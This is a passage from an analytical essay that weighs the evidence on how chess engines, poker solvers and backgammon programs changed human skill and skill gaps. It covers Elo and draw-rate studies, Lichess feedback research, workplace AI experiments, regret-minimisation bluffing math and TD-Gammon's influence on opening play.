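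Juniors may also have kept improving during the pandemic while their ratings stood still. Viswanath (2016) had already found in *Elo Ratings* that juniors were underrated by up to 50 points on average relative to adults. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who screens tournaments for cheating, estimated in *Pandemic Lag* (2021) that young players were gaining about 15 points a month, and the youngest about 25. At the lower rate, a player would gain 270 points in eighteen months. According to an article on Lichess, a free chess site, many juniors returned with ratings a few hundred points below their true strength.

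Underrated juniors explain the poor results of favourites quite well, but they are a worse explanation for draws. Suppose six in ten players are juniors who play 200 points above their ratings, and everyone else's rating is accurate. Now take games between two players rated 2000. In 36% of them both players are juniors, who draw like two 2200s, or 35% of the time. In 16% neither is, and they draw 30% of the time. In the other 48%, a true 2200 faces a true 2000, and such mismatches used to end in a draw only about 25% of the time. The overall draw rate is

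$$0.36 \times 35 + 0.16 \times 30 + 0.48 \times 25 \approx 29\%$$

This is slightly lower than it would be if all the ratings were accurate, but the observed rate rose to 35%. The result would differ if juniors mostly played each other, as they do in youth events.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out that a temporary disruption should have faded, but the draw rate was still high in late 2023. This is good evidence against the idea that players were rusty or cautious after the lockdowns, but weaker evidence against lagging ratings, since *Pandemic Lag* predicted that the correction would take years. Splitting the games by age would help settle the question, but Ben-Moshe and Genesove do not do this.

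### Was it the new engine?

The economists propose Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020, as the cause. It was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network and was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor on the scale used for engines. However, Ben-Moshe and Genesove have no data on moves or engine use, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the engine's effect from other lasting changes during the pandemic. They did rule out a relevant change in the draw rules.

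There are reasons to doubt that the new engine caused most of the improvement. Older engines had been far stronger than any club player for decades, so they already met the condition Gaessler and Piezunka identified, that the machine be better than its user. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that players still distrusted engines in closed, strategic positions, and that the neural network removed this doubt. That explanation is plausible for a master preparing openings, but it is hard to see why the change would matter so much to someone rated 1700, who could learn plenty from the older version.

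The draw rate had already reached a new high in November 2020, only two months after the release, when few people were playing in tournaments. Players are unlikely to have become 150 points stronger that quickly, and the unusual selection of people still playing probably explains some of the early rise. For the later years, the boom in online play is at least as plausible a cause as the new engine, and many online players also had an engine check their games afterwards.

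### Evidence from graded moves

Grading the moves would be a more direct test. Regan's method uses engine evaluations to predict how likely players of each rating are to choose each legal move, then finds the rating that best fits the moves someone played. This accounts for how hard the positions were. Because Regan trained the model on games from 2010 to 2019, a player rated 2000 after Covid who plays as well as a 2144-rated player did in those years should get a measured rating of about 2144.

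In *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), Regan applied this to two large July 2023 tournaments, in Astana and Biel. More than half the players were young people whose ratings he had already raised to allow for the pandemic, by an average of 229 points in Astana and 242 in Biel. With these adjustments, the Astana players had an average rating of 2341 and a measured level of 2347. In Biel the figures were 2408 and 2383.

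This makes a substantial hidden improvement among the adults unlikely. The draw-based formula implies that a player rated between 2200 and 2300 should perform 80 to 100 points above that rating. In Astana, 45 of the 108 players had no adjustment. If they had all outperformed their ratings by that much, the field's measured level should have been about 35 to 40 points above the adjusted average. It was 6 points above in Astana and 25 below in Biel. This is only moderate evidence, because the adjustments for juniors are rough and could hide an adult gain if they are too generous. It also comes from fairly strong tournaments.

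Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, concludes that online chess and study developed juniors just as well as slow in-person tournaments. That is impressive for a period with hardly any tournaments, but it does not suggest that the new engines made juniors improve unusually fast.

The best evidence on ordinary adults comes from the same presentation. Players rated between 2000 and 2200, apparently at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, played at a measured level of 2175, give or take 35. Regan doesn't give their average rating, but if it was about 2100, they played about 75 points above it, while the draw-based formula predicts 123. Some or all of the 75 points could be rating deflation, because older players had been losing points to underrated juniors. For adult club players, a gain of between zero and about 75 points fits these measurements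 better than a gain of 150 or 200.

Records that cover more years provide little evidence about amateurs. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) covers 3.4 million games played from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2000 or above, and finds that games have become longer since the mid-1980s. This may be because players lose early less often, but it could also reflect a change in style, and the trend began long before strong engines were common.

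A better study would follow adults rated between 1500 and 2200 who played both before and after 2020, grade their moves with the same engine, and compare their play in positions of similar difficulty. It would also need to record who had trained with an engine, because better moves could result from Stockfish 12 or from a year spent playing online.

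## Did AI narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak players?

Weak players make more mistakes than strong ones, so they should have more to gain from an engine that points them out. But learning from an engine also takes skill. A player has to choose which games to review, work out why a suggested move is good, and recognise similar positions later, and strong players are probably better at this. Engines will narrow the skill gap if how much a player has left to learn matters more than how well they use advice, and widen it if the reverse is true.

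### An experiment with a human adviser

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested these predictions with human advice. They asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge how large an advantage one side had in 20 chess positions, choosing from four answers. The players then saw someone else's answers and could change their own. For half the positions, the adviser was a master who was rated 2335, stronger than any participant, and had answered 75% correctly.

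After seeing the master's answers, the stronger half of the players improved from 41.2% correct to 50.8%, and the weaker half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Both groups gained 9.6 percentage points, so the gap stayed the same. If everyone had copied the master, they would all have scored 75%, and the gap would have disappeared.

Weaker players were about as willing to follow advice as stronger ones. When players knew that the adviser was a master and disagreed with him, the weaker ones kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger ones 53%. Ignoring good advice hurt the weaker players more, because their own answers were more often wrong. They should therefore have gained somewhat more from advice than the stronger players, so the exactly equal gains may partly be chance. The experiment could detect only a large narrowing of the gap, and its regression estimates weakly suggest a small one.

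Both predictions can also be right at once. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* found in a controlled experiment that AI helped people of low ability more, but among people of equal ability, it was more helpful to those who judged their own ability accurately. The paper estimates that AI would reduce inequality nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly. But chess players can judge their ability from their ratings, so misjudged ability is a less likely explanation for what happened in Lebanon.

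### Who asks for engine feedback?

Few players have a master to review their games, but anyone on Lichess can have Stockfish check a finished game for free. It grades every move and shows what would have been better. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied who uses this feature and whether it helps. Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed but not who requested the analysis, so they looked at games against bots, where it was almost certainly the human player who did. Their data cover 403,010 games by 52,251 people, up to the first 50 games from each person.

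Players requested feedback on only 15% of these games, and the typical player apparently never did. The main analysis had to exclude players who had analysed all or none of their games, as well as those with too few games, which left only 8,304 players.

Players also asked for feedback on about 21% of the games they had won or drawn but only 11% of the games they had lost, although players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players had only somewhat better habits. A player rated about 300 points above another had 23% higher odds of reviewing a loss, which would raise an 11% chance to about 13%.

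### Does the feedback help?

In a 2024 abstract that is still in circulation, Riedl and Bogert reported that feedback on failures improves later performance and feedback on successes reduces it. They still find this pattern in the revised paper, but they no longer think the feedback causes it.

The differences are small. Each loss a player had reviewed was associated with 0.05 points higher accuracy in later games, and each reviewed success with 0.05 points lower accuracy. Ten reviewed losses would therefore correspond to an improvement of only half a point, on a scale from 0 to 100 where accuracy averaged 88 with a standard deviation of 6.5.

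Self-selection could easily produce a difference of this size. Suppose a player decides in March to take chess seriously. She starts reviewing her losses, but she also concentrates harder and solves puzzles every evening. Comparing her April games with her February games controls for her talent, which has not changed, but not for her new enthusiasm.

Riedl and Bogert try to remove the influence of motivation with a method called a control function. In simplified form, it has two steps:

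$$A = \pi Z + v$$

$$Y = \beta A + \rho \hat{v} + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is how much feedback a player has used, and $Z$ is something that changes $A$ without otherwise affecting how well the player plays. The remainder $v$ is the part of $A$ that $Z$ does not explain, and it should contain the player's motivation. The second step predicts later accuracy $Y$ from $A$ and the estimated remainder $\hat{v}$. If $Z$ is a good choice, $\beta$ is the effect of the feedback itself.

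They use two versions of $Z$. One is whether the player has used the feature before, since even a keen player cannot use a feature she has not discovered. The other is how many games other people analysed on the same day, which should fall when the servers have problems. They correct for losing in a similar way, using factors such as the opponent's strength and recent results.

With these corrections, the estimated effect of feedback rounds to zero, whether the player reviewed losses or successes. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have learned as much in other ways.

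This conclusion depends on the choices of $Z$, and the more important one is doubtful. Many people probably discover the analysis button by looking for it when they become more interested in improving, which is the kind of change the method is supposed to remove. Riedl and Bogert control for how long people have been on the site and how many games they have played, but those controls do not capture a sudden increase in interest. The number of games that other people analysed barely predicts a player's own use, so it cannot do much to make the estimate more reliable.

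The method also gives unstable results elsewhere in the paper. When it is applied to players' choice of which games to review, their strong reluctance to review losses becomes a slight preference for reviewing them, with a corrected estimate of 0.14 and a standard error of 1.27. A closely related model gives −0.06.

The short time span is another limitation. Players took an average of 53 days to play 50 games against bots, and few people become much better at chess in two months, with or without an engine. The study is good evidence that simple comparisons overstate how much engine feedback helps casual players. It is much weaker evidence that the feedback has no effect, and it provides little evidence about studying with an engine for years.

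### Do strong players pull ahead?

Riedl and Bogert also use a machine-learning method to estimate how the benefit varies with skill. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 points for the weaker half. Since stronger players were also more likely to review their losses, the researchers conclude that access to AI widens the skill gap.

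That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the estimates are not corrected for self-selection. If feedback has no effect of its own, the stronger players would have pulled ahead without it, and AI did not widen the gap. Otherwise, the null result in the previous analysis is wrong. Riedl and Bogert reply that the pattern that actually occurs determines how skill is distributed in future, whatever its cause. That is true, but it describes a population that has AI and does not show whether the gap would be narrower without it.

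The data support the more modest conclusion that free access to an excellent engine did not make weak players catch up, because most of them didn't use it and those who did use it improved more slowly than strong players.

### Less variety in openings

If everyone consults the same engine, their play may become more alike. To test this, Riedl and Bogert calculated a daily index of opening variety, which falls when more games follow the same few openings. They looked at 42 Lichess updates between November 2020 and June 2023. Based on the release notes, 24 affected the analysis feature and 18 did not.

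In the 15 days after an update to the analysis feature, variety was 0.14 standard deviations lower than in the 15 days before, while after other updates it was 0.19 higher. With 30 days on each side, the fall was 0.27 and the rise was 0.17. Variety changed little around 100 randomly chosen dates. Riedl and Bogert treat this as causal evidence that AI feedback reduces variety. They suggest that the other updates increased it by improving features such as puzzles, which show players a wider range of positions.

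The comparison with unrelated updates is a good idea, but there are several problems with how it works here:

- Lichess had an update about every 22 days on average, so the periods around different updates overlap, and many of the longer ones must include both kinds.
- The researchers counted an update as related to AI if its release notes contained the word "analysis". They don't show that more people used the engine afterwards.
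- Players analysed a small minority of their games, so it is hard to see how a change to the feature could alter everybody's openings within two weeks.

The evidence from individual players is more direct, though it is only a correlation. Each doubling of the number of games a player had analysed was associated with about 3% higher odds of repeating one of their last five openings, and slightly more for strong players. This effect is small, but Choi and colleagues found a much larger loss of variety among Go professionals, who converged on a few corner patterns. In both games, some of the lost variety may have been bad moves.

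### Why the studies disagree

The studies look at different people, who used AI in different ways, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Players | How they used AI | Measure | Who gained or changed more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaessler and Piezunka | Chess tournament players, 1970–2000 | Voluntary training for competition | Rating | Players weaker than the machine |
| Ben-Moshe and Genesove | Chess tournament players, 2015–2023 | Not observed | Draw rates converted into ratings | Lower-rated players |
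| Choi and colleagues on opening moves | Go professionals | Voluntary training for competition | Move quality | Weaker professionals, slightly |
| Choi and colleagues on corner patterns | Go professionals | Voluntary training for competition | Use of the leading patterns | Stronger professionals |
| Riedl and Bogert | Casual online chess players | Voluntary review of games | Accuracy | Stronger players, before correcting for self-selection |
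| Bouacida and colleagues | Chess tournament players in Lebanon | None; everyone saw human advice | Correct evaluations | Neither |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how strong the programs were compared with their users. Club players could learn a lot from the chess computers of the 1980s but grandmasters could learn very little, so those computers were almost bound to narrow the gap. Modern engines are far better than everyone, so weaker players are no longer the only ones who can learn from them. This fits the nearly equal gains among Go professionals.

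Once everyone can learn from the program, effort should matter more. Professionals and serious tournament players have a strong reason to study their losses, but someone playing a bot after work may just want confirmation that they played well in a win. Even people who want to improve can use AI badly when they can choose how to use it. In a training experiment that INSEAD Knowledge describes, chess students who could ask for help whenever they wanted increased their requests from about 5 per game to 11 over 12 weeks, although they understood that this was bad for their learning.

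Some of the disagreement is only about how to measure the gap. Suppose a weaker professional loses 3 percentage points of winning chance per move and a stronger one loses 2, and both then halve their losses, to 1.5 and 1. The gap shrinks from 1 point to half a point, but the weaker player still loses one and a half times as much as the stronger one. Choi and colleagues report improvements as percentages of each group's earlier losses, so similar percentages mean that the absolute gap in opening play narrowed.

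None of these studies settles what happened to the gap among ordinary players. Ben-Moshe and Genesove study the broadest population, but their estimates are least reliable for the weaker players, who supposedly gained the most. My best guess is that engines slightly narrowed the gap among serious competitors, and that casual players who never review their games fell further behind those who do.

### The gain from using AI and the number who use it

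A tool can help weak users more than strong ones and still widen the gap, if few weak people use it. For any group,

$$\text{average gain} = \text{share who use the tool} \times \text{average gain per user}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that training with an engine adds 20 rating points to a weak player and 10 to a strong one. If 10% of weak players and 50% of strong players train with it, the weak group gains 2 points on average and the strong group gains 5. The gap grows by 3 points, even though training with the engine helps a weak player twice as much.

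In an experiment, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The agents could ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings used the assistant 39.3% of the time, while the fifth with the highest ratings used it 18.3% of the time.

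On a five-point scale, the researchers estimate that going from no use to constant use would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.14 points and lower the best agents' ratings by 1.51. Multiplying by actual use gives

$$0.393 \times 2.14 \approx 0.84 \qquad\qquad 0.183 \times (-1.51) \approx -0.28$$

These are close to the measured effects of having access, which were +0.81 and −0.28. Here the weakest agents used the tool more and gained more from it, and both differences narrowed the gap. But about a quarter of the narrowing came from the best agents getting worse. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more, so customers waited longer for replies.

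In other occupations, the people most likely to use AI are not always the ones who benefit most. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that less experienced programmers were more likely to use AI. But Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 programmers and found that the productivity gains were concentrated among the experienced (cited in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Based on usage alone, we would expect the gap between programmers to be narrowing.

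### Why gaps often narrow at work

Most workplace experiments have found that weaker workers gain the most. The best-known of these, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled gained little and had slightly worse conversations.

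Cruces and colleagues found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people by even more. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose and solve in an email, and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group when neither had AI, and 0.139 higher when both did, a gap about a quarter as large.

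These results look like the opposite of what happened on Lichess, but they measure assisted performance, and the Lichess study measures how well people play alone. When people hand in the AI's answer, the gap shrinks almost automatically. Suppose that each person's result is a mixture of their own work and the AI's, with the AI's share equal to $w$. The AI's part is the same for everyone, so

$$\text{gap with AI} = (1 - w) \times \text{gap without AI}$$

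If $w$ is three-quarters, three-quarters of the gap disappears even if nobody learns anything. This is much too simple to describe the Argentine experiment, but copying was common there: 64% of the participants who used the assistant pasted a complete AI-written text into their answer. The players in Lebanon were also free to copy, but many kept their own answers, and the gap between them did not close. Chess players cannot copy during a tournament game, so $w$ is zero and the gap can change only through what each player has learned.

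The workplace exceptions support this explanation. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment that gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser. According to Harvard's D^3 Institute, performance rose by more than 15% among owners who had been doing well and fell by nearly 10% among those who had been doing badly. Both groups used the adviser about equally often and asked similar questions, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Owners have to use their own judgement to turn the AI's advice into profit, much as chess players have to use theirs to benefit from an engine's advice.

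Cruces and colleagues observed the same people with an AI assistant and then without it. Right after the task, they took the assistant away and asked participants questions about the problem they had just worked on. Among people who had used no AI, the more educated group scored 0.300 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. Among those who had been given the assistant, it scored 0.200 higher, and the difference between these two gaps could easily be chance. AI had cut the gap by three-quarters during the task, but most of it had returned a few minutes later.

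Participants who got a lot of help from the assistant did very well on the task however long they spent on it, but those who spent more time scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions than those who spent less. Nobody assigned them to work longer, so those who did may have been more able or more interested. Riedl and Bogert faced the same difficulty with chess players who review their losses.

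## What did solvers do to poker and backgammon?

A chess engine can give the best move. In poker, a player who always plays the same cards the same way soon reveals them to opponents, so a solver instead gives a probability for each action, such as betting 70% of the time and checking (declining to bet) the other 30%. Professionals now study these probabilities closely, but there is little data on how much this has improved their play. Backgammon has a much better measure of skill and a well-documented case of a program changing how experts play.

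### How a solver learns

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with betting before and after each stage. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a solution to the two-player form with fixed bet sizes, the smallest version that people play competitively. The solution uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for games with hidden cards.

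The program plays both sides. At each decision, it works out how much every possible action would have won, including those it didn't take, and compares this with what its current strategy wins on average. The difference is the action's regret. The program adds up these regrets over many rounds, and in the next round it picks action $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

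where $R(a)$ is the total regret for that action. Suppose the totals in some situation are −4 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising. The program will then call three-quarters of the time and raise one-quarter of the time. It won't fold until the total for folding becomes positive.

Both sides adjust like this. If one side bluffs too much, the other builds up regret for not calling and starts to call more, which makes bluffing unprofitable. The strategies may keep swinging, but in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

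*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) notes that nobody has proved this for three or more players. The methods still seem to work in practice. Pluribus won money over 10,000 hands from a rotating group of 15 professionals, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. But "optimal" advice for a full table rests on results like this one and lacks the guarantee that exists for two players.

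Bowling and colleagues sped up the method by resetting negative totals to zero, so that an action that once looked bad can come back into use as soon as it does well. The computation still took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes) per hand from the resulting program, Cepheus. If that opponent played 12 hours a day for 70 years, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

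### How often to bluff

A small example shows what an equilibrium looks like. The pot holds $100 and all the cards have been dealt. Anna has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. She can bet $100 or check, and if she bets, Ben can only call or fold. Anna always bets her unbeatable hands, but she has to decide how often to bluff with the worthless ones.

Let $b$ be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If Ben calls, he wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. He gains nothing by either calling or folding when

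$$200b - 100(1-b) = 0, \quad \text{so } b = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Now let $c$ be how often Ben calls. A bluff wins $100 if he folds and loses $100 if he calls, so Anna gains nothing by bluffing more or less when

$$100(1-c) - 100c = 0, \quad \text{so } c = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In 200 hands, Anna bets her 100 unbeatable hands and bluffs with 50 of the 100 worthless ones. The table gives her average winnings per hand for this strategy and two others.

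| Anna bluffs with | Ben always folds | Ben calls half the time | Ben always calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of her worthless hands | $50 | $75 | $100 |
| Half of them (equilibrium) | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| All of them | $100 | $75 | $50 |

If Ben calls half the time, it makes no difference how often Anna bluffs. Bluffing with everything costs her $25 a hand only if Ben notices and starts calling every time. But then he has left the equilibrium too, and if Anna notices and stops bluffing, she wins $100 a hand.

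Some mistakes cost money against anyone. If Anna has an unbeatable hand and her opponent calls bets half the time, she wins $100 by checking but would win $150 on average by betting. Many other errors do little damage until an opponent targets them. Bowling and colleagues found an extreme case among older poker programs. A perfect opponent would have won 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean 2009, but Cepheus won only 19 thousandths because it plays its equilibrium strategy and doesn't look for weaknesses.

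A player who learns equilibrium play therefore mainly learns how not to be exploited. Exploiting weak opponents is a separate skill. According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*, some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to the solver's strategy and departing from it only after observing opponents' mistakes. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, departs from it less against opponents who seem as good as he is.

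### What players take from a solver

The easiest part to learn is what to do before any shared cards appear. There are only 169 strategically different starting hands, which fit on a 13-by-13 chart. Cepheus confirmed the conventional wisdom that a player who acts first should almost never just call. It also plays more hands than most people when it is not the dealer, and re-raises more often with low pairs.

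Nobody could memorise the rest. Even after Bowling and colleagues merged equivalent situations, two-player poker with fixed bets had 13.8 trillion decision points. Reading through them at one per second would take more than 400,000 years. Frontier Economics' *Nashing in* estimates that two-player poker has around $10^{160}$ possible situations when players can choose the size of their bets.

Professionals therefore memorise the solver's answers for simple, common situations and look for general lessons for other situations. Luckbox's *Play Poker Like a Machine* gives an example for betting after the first three shared cards. A player whose possible hands are stronger overall than the opponent's should bet often but small. Otherwise the player should bet rarely but large, mostly with very strong hands and some that could still improve. A rule like this is easy to apply but less precise than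 the solver's answers, and players usually have to work out the reason for it themselves.

The best-known lesson is about large bets. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot. Strong players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

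The bluffing example shows why overbets can work. For a pot $P$ and a bet $B$, the equilibrium values are

$$b = \frac{B}{P + 2B} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{P}{P + B}$$

If Anna bets $1,000 into the $100 pot, about 48% of her bets should be bluffs, and Ben should call only about 9% of the time. Her average winnings rise from $75 to about $95 per hand. This gain depends on Anna bluffing in the right proportion and on her good hands being unbeatable. In a real game, Ben will sometimes have the better hand, so huge bets are right much less often.

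### From research programs to commercial solvers

Early poker programs relied on hand-written betting rules. *PokerSkill* (2026) credits the introduction of regret minimisation in 2007 with transforming the field. Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost a match against professionals that year and narrowly won one in 2008. In January 2015 the Alberta researchers announced Cepheus and put it on a website where anybody could play against it and look up its strategy.

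Libratus, which beat poker professionals in 2017, needed far more computing power than ordinary players had. It used over 7,000 times the processing power of a high-end laptop, according to Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker*. Commercial solvers need much less because they usually solve one situation at a time, after the user enters the hands each player might hold and the bet sizes to consider.

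Scientific American dates the flurry of commercial solvers to after Pluribus appeared in 2019, though PioSOLVER, one of the best known, was already on sale in 2015. Within a few years, a professional could get advice on almost any situation for a few hundred dollars. Training companies now run very strong programs too. *PokerSkill* describes GTO Wizard's program as the state of the art. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports that it beat Slumbot, an older research program, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand, plus or minus 41.

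### How well do people play against a near-perfect program?

The Cepheus website provided one of the few large measurements of how ordinary people do against an equilibrium strategy. Visitors using 39,564 usernames played 3.56 million hands over about two years. Most quit before finishing one 100-hand match, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands.

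Ranking these players by their results would mostly have picked out the lucky ones, so the researchers used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five groups and the other half to measure how each group did. The weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the strongest fifth lost 87. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. PsOpti4, a program from 2003, lost about 75, slightly less than the strongest group, though PsOpti4's figure has a wide margin of error.

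So even fairly committed visitors were far from equilibrium play. But the figures are totals for the whole period, and nobody recorded which visitors had studied with a solver. The totals can't show whether people were getting better, or whether solvers helped.

Luck makes that question very hard to answer from winnings alone. In this form of poker, results vary by about 5 big blinds from hand to hand, so the margin of error on a player's average after $n$ hands, in thousandths of a big blind, is roughly

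$$\frac{1.96 \times 5000}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 500 hands this is about 440. It falls to 50, the size of a good professional's edge, only after about 38,000 hands.

Grading decisions would remove most of the luck, as it does in chess and Go, but it requires records that include the hidden cards. Yi and Yi say that online platforms and televised tournaments generate billions of recorded hands a year. Yet *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) was still proposing an open database of poker hands like those for chess.

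A 2010 analysis of online poker by Siler, cited in *Beyond Chance* (2015), found that players differed less in both style and results as the stakes rose. That was before solvers, so even if today's high-stakes players all seem about equally good, solvers aren't necessarily the reason. There is even less public data on whether profits have become concentrated among fewer players, too little to support a conclusion either way.

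### What professionals report

Most of the evidence that solvers changed poker is therefore testimony. Liv Boeree, a former professional who won a World Series of Poker title, told Scientific American that anyone playing for high stakes without a solver would get "eaten alive", and that most players who rejected solvers fell behind. Brown says that all professionals now train with bots and that overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

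These accounts agree, and insiders are unlikely to be wrong about how their colleagues study. The accounts are less reliable about what solvers caused and how large the effect was. Brown helped build Libratus, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence, and in the version that Dharna and colleagues print, the words crediting Libratus for the popularity of overbets are an editorial insertion in square brackets. Players who did not adopt solvers may also have been less ambitious or less willing to study in general. Top players quite likely learned a lot from solvers, but nobody can say how much of a big blind per hand they gained from it.

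### How edges can shrink without anyone learning

Professionals' winnings can also fall when the weakest players leave. Poker players win money only from each other, and the house takes a fee, so a professional's income depends on who else is playing.

Suppose each player's hourly winnings in dollars equal their skill minus the average skill of everyone in the game. The game has 40 beginners with a skill of 0, 40 regulars with a skill of 10, and 20 professionals with a skill of 20, so the average is 8. In the first change in the table below, 30 beginners leave. In the second, everyone stays, but the beginners improve from 0 to about 8.6.

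| | Beginners | Regulars | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | −$8.00 | +$2.00 | +$12.00 |
| 30 beginners leave | −$11.40 | −$1.40 | +$8.60 |
| All the beginners improve | −$2.90 | −$1.40 | +$8.60 |

Whether the beginners study hard or quit, professionals lose over a quarter of their income and regulars go from winning to losing. Neither group could tell from its own results which had happened. Elo ratings have the same problem. A fall in professional win rates after 2015 would therefore be weak evidence that ordinary players had learned from solvers. Departures can also lead to more departures, because regulars who have started to lose may quit too, which raises the average skill level again.

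*Poker as a Skill Game* (2014) simulated poker games and found that how much they rewarded skill depended on how many players behaved rationally and whether players changed their behaviour over time.

It is unclear whether solvers drove weak players away. Boeree told Scientific American that poker had been booming since Covid and that the World Series of Poker had just drawn more players than ever, which makes a general exodus unlikely. But the World Series consists of in-person tournaments, and weak players may still have left high-stakes online games, where a solver-trained opponent would cost them the most.

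### How TD-Gammon changed backgammon openings

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board, and a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. Players have long faced a dilemma when they open with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. They normally use the larger number to bring a checker closer to home. They can then use the 1 to "slot" a valuable point, which means leaving a lone checker there in the hope of covering it next turn, or to "split" their two checkers at the far end of the board, which is safer.

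*In the Beginning* (1983), by the backgammon champion and writer Bill Robertie, surveyed recent matches by 16 of the best players and reported that they had slotted every time with a 2-1 or a 5-1, and 98% of the time with a 4-1.

In its last reported test, TD-Gammon lost to Robertie by only one point over 40 games. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated splitting above slotting. A few top players then tried splitting and did well in tournaments. Tesauro (1995) wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that nearly everyone now split and that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

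Tesauro created the program, and the change was probably less complete than his account suggests. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that many players switched right away because they trusted the computer, while some of the top players held out. The news also hadn't reached everyone by March 1995, when a player who had just read Tesauro's article wrote to an online newsgroup that all this was new to him. Woolsey (1995), *Opening Rolls*, preserves the exchange.

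The players who held out had a good argument that the early programs might have undervalued the slot. Slotting leads to more back games, in which a player who has fallen far behind holds points deep in the opponent's home area and waits for a chance to hit, and the early programs played these badly. As later programs got better at back games, the slot did rise in value for all three rolls. Robertie concludes that it is the right play with a 2-1, clearly wrong with a 4-1, and only slightly worse than splitting with a 5-1.

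Experts who copied the early programs on all three rolls therefore improved their play with a 4-1 and probably made it worse with a 2-1. They were also partly returning to an old habit, since according to Robertie, splitting had been the accepted play with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s.

The better programs also led to a better explanation. With a 4-1, the checker that moves four points lands where 30 of the 36 possible next rolls will make a good blocking point, so there is no need to take a risk. With a 2-1, the checker lands somewhere much less useful, so the risk is worth taking. Robertie draws the general rule that players should take risks when their position is unlikely to improve by itself. Unlike a memorised opening, that rule can help in positions a player has never seen.

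### What error rates can show

Backgammon programs compare moves with rollouts, in which the computer plays the position after each candidate move to the end thousands of times, with different dice, and compares the average results. The program makes mistakes in these games, but Tesauro reports that experts trusted the results in most normal positions, even from programs of only intermediate strength. TD-Gammon could also choose good moves without a rollout. Its estimate of a position was often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the candidate moves lead to very similar positions, so the errors were nearly the same and mostly cancelled out in the comparison.

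Players also use programs to grade whole matches. The usual measure is the performance rating, or PR, from *eXtreme Gammon*, a program released in 2009:

$$\text{PR} = 500 \times \text{average expected points lost per decision}$$

PR counts only decisions that aren't obvious, and lower is better. A player who gives up 1.2 points over 100 such decisions loses an average of 0.012 per decision, for a PR of 6. The program classes a PR of 5 to 7.5 as expert, 2.5 to 5 as world class, and below 2.5 as world champion. Like move quality in chess and Go, PR is an absolute measure, and it removes most of the luck of the dice.

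This makes it possible to grade a match from decades ago. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a natural-looking play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's rollout later showed that another play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. An error of that size adds about 0.5 to a player's PR over 100 decisions. A modern player could find this mistake with a laptop.

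Comparing eras fairly requires grading every match with the same program at the same settings. Even the labels differ between programs. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, a page in the free program's manual, defines "world class" as a loss of 0.002 to 0.005 points per move, while eXtreme Gammon defines it as 0.005 to 0.010 per counted decision.

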